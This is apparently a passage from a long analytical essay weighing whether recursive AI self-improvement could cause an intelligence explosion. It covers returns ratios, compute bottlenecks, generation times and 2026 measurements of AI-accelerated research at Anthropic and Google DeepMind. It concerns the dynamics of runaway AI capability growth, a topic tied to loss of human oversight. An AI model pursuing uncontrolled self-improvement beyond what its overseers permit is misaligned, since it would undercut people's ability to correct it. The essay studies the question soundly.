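Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but later ones take hours or days. In the 1950s the US drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

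His best-known example is the chip industry, where research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, the rate known as Moore's law, only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

Thorstad argues that improvements would also get harder to find for AIs doing the research, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Human research slows partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and he grants that this would slow AI less, since AI is good at absorbing large amounts of knowledge. But even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

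The growth equation already includes this decline, as β. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, and almost everyone who uses the equation agrees. But an explosion requires β to be smaller than λ, and the chip figures he uses to argue against an explosion suggest that it is. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives a returns ratio of about five. If chips had been doing the research, and their research output had grown in step with their capacity, the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity would not have prevented an explosion.

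Chip capacity is not the same as research ability, and progress in chips also depended on factories that now cost billions of dollars each. Still, Moore's law shows that ideas can get much harder to find while improvement far outpaces the growing difficulty.

Thorstad is more convincing about how long fast growth lasts. He cites a 1960 model that fitted accelerating growth to past population figures and extrapolated to an infinite world population by 2026. The population is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection he uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person has a similar weakness, because it covers only one moment very early in the history of computing, when the easiest improvements had yet to be found. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than him but much worse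 at designing computers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence.

Thorstad makes the same complaint about Bostrom, who models the rate of AI improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain requires. This is close to the race in Jones's equation. Bostrom gives examples of easy gains, such as simplifying a simulated brain so that it runs faster, or training an AI on a larger library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible and may come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue through many orders of magnitude.

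That is a fair objection to the theories Thorstad criticizes, which require growth to continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but it is less reassuring about smaller gaps. He says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If the returns ratio stayed above 1 for ten doublings and then collapsed, AI would still be about a thousand times as efficient as when it started.

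### The argument from chess

In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, computer scientist Edward Felten made a different case against an explosion, based on the Elo ratings of chess programs. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the available points. For more than thirty years, the ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line, although computing power and the performance of chess algorithms were both growing exponentially.

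Designing better machines might be like this too. If so, every fixed gain in design ability would require multiplying the designer's intelligence, and intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, which Felten describes as "barely more than linear". Felten finds this very plausible, without claiming to know it, and thinks believers in an explosion have to explain why machine design wouldn't work this way. Thorstad reports that performance has also improved linearly as computing grew exponentially in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

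Ord answers that Elo is a logarithmic scale. It comes from a simpler model that gives each player a strength, where the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Gaining 100 Elo points multiplies a player's strength by about 1.8, and gaining 400 multiplies it by ten. A program that gained 40 points every year would therefore become ten times as strong every decade. The same chess results would count as linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in strength.

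Felten's formula is just as sensitive to the choice of scale. If intelligence in the formula is a rating like Elo, then when the rating grows as T log T, strength grows as T^T, which is faster than any exponential.

This removes the chess argument against an explosion but doesn't provide an argument for one, because neither scale measures how quickly a machine can do AI research. Thorstad challenges believers in an explosion to name a plausible measure of ability that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Ord warns against reading too much into this measure too, because a model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task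 in METR's test but could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

Eth and Davidson avoid the difficulty by counting an improvement in capability as one doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. This definition is sensible, but nobody can apply it directly to the historical record, so researchers have mostly measured efficiency instead.

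### Estimates of the returns ratio

If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the returns ratio is efficiency's growth rate divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the ratio this way and compares the result with earlier estimates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied on computer vision, while *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looked at several fields of AI. Tadepalli also includes a 2024 estimate by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess.

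| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

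Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Chess has the lowest estimate, so Felten may have picked a field where ideas run out faster than programs improve.

The table also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. Chan and colleagues quote their central values, between 1.2 and 1.9, from Ho and Whitfill.

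Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That time depends heavily on the ratio. In the model above, with a first doubling of six months and no duplicated effort, the tenfold rise takes about 19 months at a ratio of 1.9 and more than four years at 1.2.

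Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Tadepalli's figures show how much the choice of input can matter. He estimates that efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and compares this with growth in the staff of leading AI companies, which has been about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth rates (0.92 by 0.86) gives a ratio of 1.07. If he also counted the computing power used in experiments, research effort would have grown faster and the ratio would fall to 0.8. If he instead used research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who have increased by only about 23% a year, the ratio would be above 4.

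The output is no easier to measure. Half the weight in Tadepalli's efficiency figure goes to a study of the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study found that, after allowing for better hardware, the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to three studies of training, two of which found that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight or nine months.

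In the third study, Gundlach and colleagues found hardly any progress that didn't depend on the scale of training. They rebuilt old language-model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, some of the apparent improvement in software came from using it on much bigger computers. That would be a serious problem for a software intelligence explosion, because the stock of chips would be fixed.

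### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli also criticises the standard equation for treating research labour as a single quantity, which means enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and for the same reason objects to treating many copies of a mediocre AI as equal to one excellent AI.

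His model splits research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI gets plenty of its own tasks done while people struggle to keep up with the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

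How much the human tasks slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and computing power is unlimited. If the elasticity is zero, abundance in one task can't compensate at all for scarcity in another, and research output can rise at most tenfold, as people move to the remaining tenth of the work. Thorstad reaches the same figure by arguing that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times as fast. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61, the maximum rises to about 370-fold. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows the value from a model of how AI could automate the economy.

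Each condition has its own returns ratio, and both must be above 1. The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table. The capability ratio is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli calculates it from the growth of METR's time horizon and the way work is spread across short and long tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs.

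The capability ratio appears to be well above the threshold, but it depends on an estimate of how much work lies in long tasks, which is based on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks that took more than one hour cuts that estimate by more than half, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for all the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, given ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

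The comparison between the two conditions is more robust. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while all the other inputs together account for 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. In the central case, lowering the efficiency ratio by only about 6% would bring it down to the threshold.

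The model includes the computing power that companies need to run automated researchers, but not what they need to train new systems and run experiments. If training or experiments held research back, the model would make an explosion look more likely than it is. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely. The model assumes that people always do some tasks, so it can't describe full automation. It also treats an AI with much better judgement than any human about which research directions to pursue as more efficient only at that task, although such judgement might speed up everything else.

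Other economists are similarly unsure. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) summarises a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. They were most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI gets better at research without getting better at much else. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They call their numerical estimates very loose.

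Better data would narrow these ranges, but even a precise measurement of today's ratio couldn't settle whether an explosion will happen. The equation assumes that λ and β stay the same however capable AI becomes, which Ord points out is an assumption about the whole curve. If they change, strong returns later could make up for weak returns now, or the reverse. Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers generalises from a single moment therefore applies equally to a sceptic who measures a ratio of 0.8 and concludes that AI can never take off. Ord treats a ratio above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a ratio below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how the ratio changes as AI improves and how far companies can shorten the time between generations of AI.

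## Would scarce chips, slow experiments and long training runs hold the process back?

AI researchers can rarely tell whether an idea will work just by thinking about it. They train one model with the change and another without it, then compare the results, and this takes chips. If a company gained a million automated researchers overnight, it would have no more chips to run experiments on than before. According to the bottleneck objection, extra thinking would soon stop helping, however good it was.

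Experiments already take most of the computing power that companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind METR's summary, cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models. Automated researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

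### How far labour can replace chips

The strength of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and chips. Economists often model two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. If both inputs have equal weight, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is the stock of chips, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and then only L grows. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2L/(1 + L). Ten times as much labour then gives 20/11, or about 1.8 times the output, and no amount of labour can double it. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and output approaches (½)^(−4), or 16 times its starting level.

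| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. In a post that Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. By its reasoning, research could run at most about five times as fast as before, and would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

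Scarce chips can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. At an elasticity of exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes about two-thirds of that spending at the leading companies. That leaves one-third for labour, so they divide their estimates of the returns ratio by three. This lowers their central estimates to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, both below 1, and the top of the language-model range to 1.07. An estimate above 1 before this division therefore supports an explosion only if experiments don't hold back the automated researchers.

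### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity, σ, for AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. If a company does its research as cheaply as it can, we can infer the elasticity from its response to prices, because compute per employee should rise by about σ per cent when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

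Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research budgets grew. Buyers do that when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no limit to what extra labour can achieve, so a value of 2.58 would largely answer the bottleneck objection.

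Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as buyers do when they have no good substitute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too. For any elasticity below 1, the model produces a software intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

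So the same purchases imply opposite answers, depending on whether research needs compute in general or experiments near the frontier, and the data are too poor to settle which. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also fits poorly with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, though the two figures may not count the same things.

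The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold. The two researchers later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

### Smaller and better experiments

Davidson thinks the elasticities from the rest of the economy are a weak guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most also measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and the estimates rise towards 1. He suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise in days or weeks.

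The economic data also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median guess was a factor of six, which is more than unlimited labour could achieve at an elasticity of 0.7, though eight guesses are weak evidence.

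More specifically, he argues that a company with abundant research labour could design each experiment more carefully, stop failures early and tune every layer of its software. It could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers, which would cancel the division by three in Ho and Whitfill's calculation.

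A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are the ones close in size to the largest training runs, and these don't take less compute as the frontier moves up. Davidson replies that, if this were holding research back, progress in algorithms should already have slowed. Over the past ten years training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

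That is a good reply to the claim that researchers need many large experiments, but a weaker one to the claim that they need more chips, because training runs were growing throughout those ten years. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past gains to innovations that depend on scale, and according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, there may be only a handful of these. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 100 and algorithm quality at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising algorithm quality to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but further improvements to the algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips.

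Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, but nobody knows how closely they resemble the formula. Josephson says in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that much depends on whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If automated researchers can find these improvements using small models, they could make progress with the chips they have.

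Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. He concludes that scarce chips probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. The lower figure would make a difference fairly early, though, because with a thousand times the labour it gives about 10 times the output, compared with 32 times at an elasticity of 1. He puts the chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. He bases much of this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and he calls the essay a rough research note.

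Loosemore and Goertzel made an older version of his argument in 2011. They observed that companies complained about the cost of good scientists but never about the slowness of nature, and inferred that more scientists would find faster ways to experiment. Leading AI companies now seem to spend about twice as much on research compute as on researchers, so that observation no longer fits AI research.

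Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments on the question, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which companies would ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Generation time

Experiments also take time, and extra researchers can't always shorten it. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so under the equation a sudden, huge increase in researchers would bring enormous progress almost immediately. In reality, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

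Long training runs cause the same kind of delay. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. If efficiency doubles, a four-month training run could take two months. But a company could keep the run at four months to train a better model, and the delay would be as long as before.

Ord builds his model of an intelligence explosion around this delay. He uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Equations like Jones's ignore it, since they assume that every small gain starts producing further gains at once. Ord compares the improvement loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step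 lasts about a tenth of a second and a continuous model works well enough, but for AI a step can last months or years.

He then asks when growth would lead to a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip round the loop takes, and let ΔAₙ be the capability it adds. Ord's theorem says that there is an asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

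- The times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grow beyond any limit.

If the times the loops take have no finite total, only a finite number of loops can finish before any given date, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the total gain stays below some limit, so does capability, however many loops there are. But if the times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many loops finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before then.

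Solomonoff's model satisfies both conditions. Each generation takes half as long as the last because the AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling in computer speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year. Ord notes that real chip progress has needed more and more labour and money, and that there are practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

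An asymptote requires generation times to shrink quickly enough, though they don't have to halve. If the loops take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total is again the harmonic series, which grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total converges to about 100.6 years. Ord uses these two series to show that larger gains per loop can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

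His example also shows that an asymptote has little to do with speed. Suppose two systems start with a capability of 1. The first follows the harmonic series, and each loop multiplies its capability, A, by 2^A. The second follows the slightly faster series, but its nth loop adds only 1/n. Only the second has an asymptote. Yet after four loops, a little over two years in, the second has reached about 3, while the first has reached a number with more than 600 digits. The second takes a century to reach 1,000, less than two days before its capability becomes infinite.

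### From seconds to decades

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. He lists loops of very different lengths. An AI might take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. Improving pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest features on chips, would take decades.

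The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains if nothing else changes. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, where AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. They expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the part that AI can't improve.

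If generation time falls to some minimum and each loop still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. Ord thinks this is quite plausible, and describes the resulting explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the loop, so the growth rate itself rises.
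3. Generation time stops falling, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling of some kind, and growth levels off.

The third phase could be extremely fast. If each loop doubles capability and automation cuts the generation time from a year to a month, capability would go from doubling each year to growing 4,096-fold each year. There would be no asymptote, and the growth rate would no longer be rising. Ord warns that his result doesn't mean self-improvement is safe or its pace manageable.

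His model gives a reason to measure generation times, and he suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report them, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. A growth rate that rises each month would not be enough to show that an asymptote was coming, because doubling times can shrink towards zero while generation time stays fixed, if each loop adds proportionately more than the last.

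### Factories and power supply

The slowest self-improvement loops are the ones that depend on chip factories and power supply. An AI might design a better chip quickly, but the chip can't speed up research until a factory has made it in quantity and a data centre has the electricity to run it. New factories and power plants take years to build.

How much scarce chips matter depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. In a six-month takeoff the stock of chips would not quite double, so treating it as fixed is reasonable. Over three years, it would grow about 36-fold at the same rate.

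The ceilings in the table above rise in proportion to the stock of chips, so even with an elasticity of 0.5, where unlimited labour can only double research output, the ceiling would rise 3.3-fold each year. In a rough calculation of current trends, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. On those figures, a severe shortage of chips would rule out an explosion, but after an initial jump in the pace of progress, AI would still improve about as quickly as it has in recent years.

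Even to keep that up, companies would have to go on expanding their computing capacity, and obstacles to that expansion could cause a slowdown. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over the past three years. Cunningham and colleagues also say the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever-larger investments in AI research. More capable AI could bring in more revenue for companies to spend on chips, but the researchers expect such economic loops to be slower than the loop in which AI improves its own software.

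## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Companies often answer this question by citing the share of their code that AI writes. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into its codebase.

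The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, because writing code is only one part of the work. If coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI cuts that to nothing, the project runs at most about 1.7 times as fast, even though AI now writes all the code. People also have to check what the AI wrote, which reduces the gain further. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes a 2025 example from Google DeepMind, whose AI system AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

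Counting lines of code has a similar problem. Engineers at Anthropic merge eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In one of METR's *Notes* from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done. So the real gain could be large but far below eightfold.

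Surveys alone can't settle how much AI has sped up AI research. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in a risk report early in 2026, METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up. Experiments have also been inconclusive. METR (2026) tested late-2025 tools on open-source developers and estimated that those from an earlier study took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect. But the experiment missed some developers and tasks, and METR thinks the gains for those could have been much higher.

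*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of the work AI does and how automation affects AI progress and human oversight. The pace of progress is harder to measure than the share of code AI writes, but it matters more for the size of the intelligence gap.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

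METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

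Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low.

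The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be explained by one unusually big jump, Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model, so progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

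METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The unreleased models are also evidence against a single jump. But a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). That would still be a substantial acceleration, though a smaller one.

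Even if progress is twice as fast, AI need not be the cause. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and that the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can thus speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast if the overall speedup is 1.9 times, or about 1.3 times as fast if it is 1.4 times.

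Readers can't check the reasons for that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

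METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to the argument that scarce chips would soon make extra research labour useless. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked for each one or how close any of them was.

### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

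A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon, a model released that October, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

DeepMind reported this steady pace even though AI was writing nearly all its code. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the company's internal figures up to September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the work repeatedly or rewrote central parts. DeepMind reports less acceleration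 than Anthropic, although its share of AI-written code is at least as high, so that share can't be what determines the pace.

On 29 November the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He told the Financial Times that RSI was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. As Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he didn't claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

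Kavukcuoglu's statement is compatible with the October report, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster. If improvements became harder to find, so that the same researchers made 20% less progress each year, AI that made them 25% more productive each year would exactly cancel the decline. AI would then be a major factor in every new model, but capability would keep improving at the same rate. The timing may also matter, because DeepMind's code figures stop in September, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining four Gemini 4 models that came out between 13 October and 18 November. A quick series of releases is weak evidence of faster progress, though, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

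The findings about Anthropic and DeepMind could also both be true. They rely on different indexes and concern different companies, which may use AI differently. METR's error margins are also wide. A true speed-up of 1.3 at Anthropic would fall within the range METR considers plausible, and an equally small change at DeepMind could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, because outsiders examined internal data and ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in compute. The evidence that the pace of research has doubled across the whole industry is much weaker, and DeepMind's experience suggests that having AI write most of the code is not enough to double it.

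### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should be arriving faster too. For METR's August note on discoveries, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected public records of progress in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the rate of discovery had changed around January 2026.

Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI discovered at least 18 of the 39. The increase was smaller among more serious flaws. In one set of figures, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number exploited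 by attackers grew by only 10%. The number exploited may still rise, because exploitation can lag discovery by months or years.

Mathematics probably accelerated too, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but paper counts, like lines of code, are a poor measure of discovery. METR also checked established lists of open problems and found three that AI had helped to solve, fully or partly, in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It called this weak evidence of acceleration.

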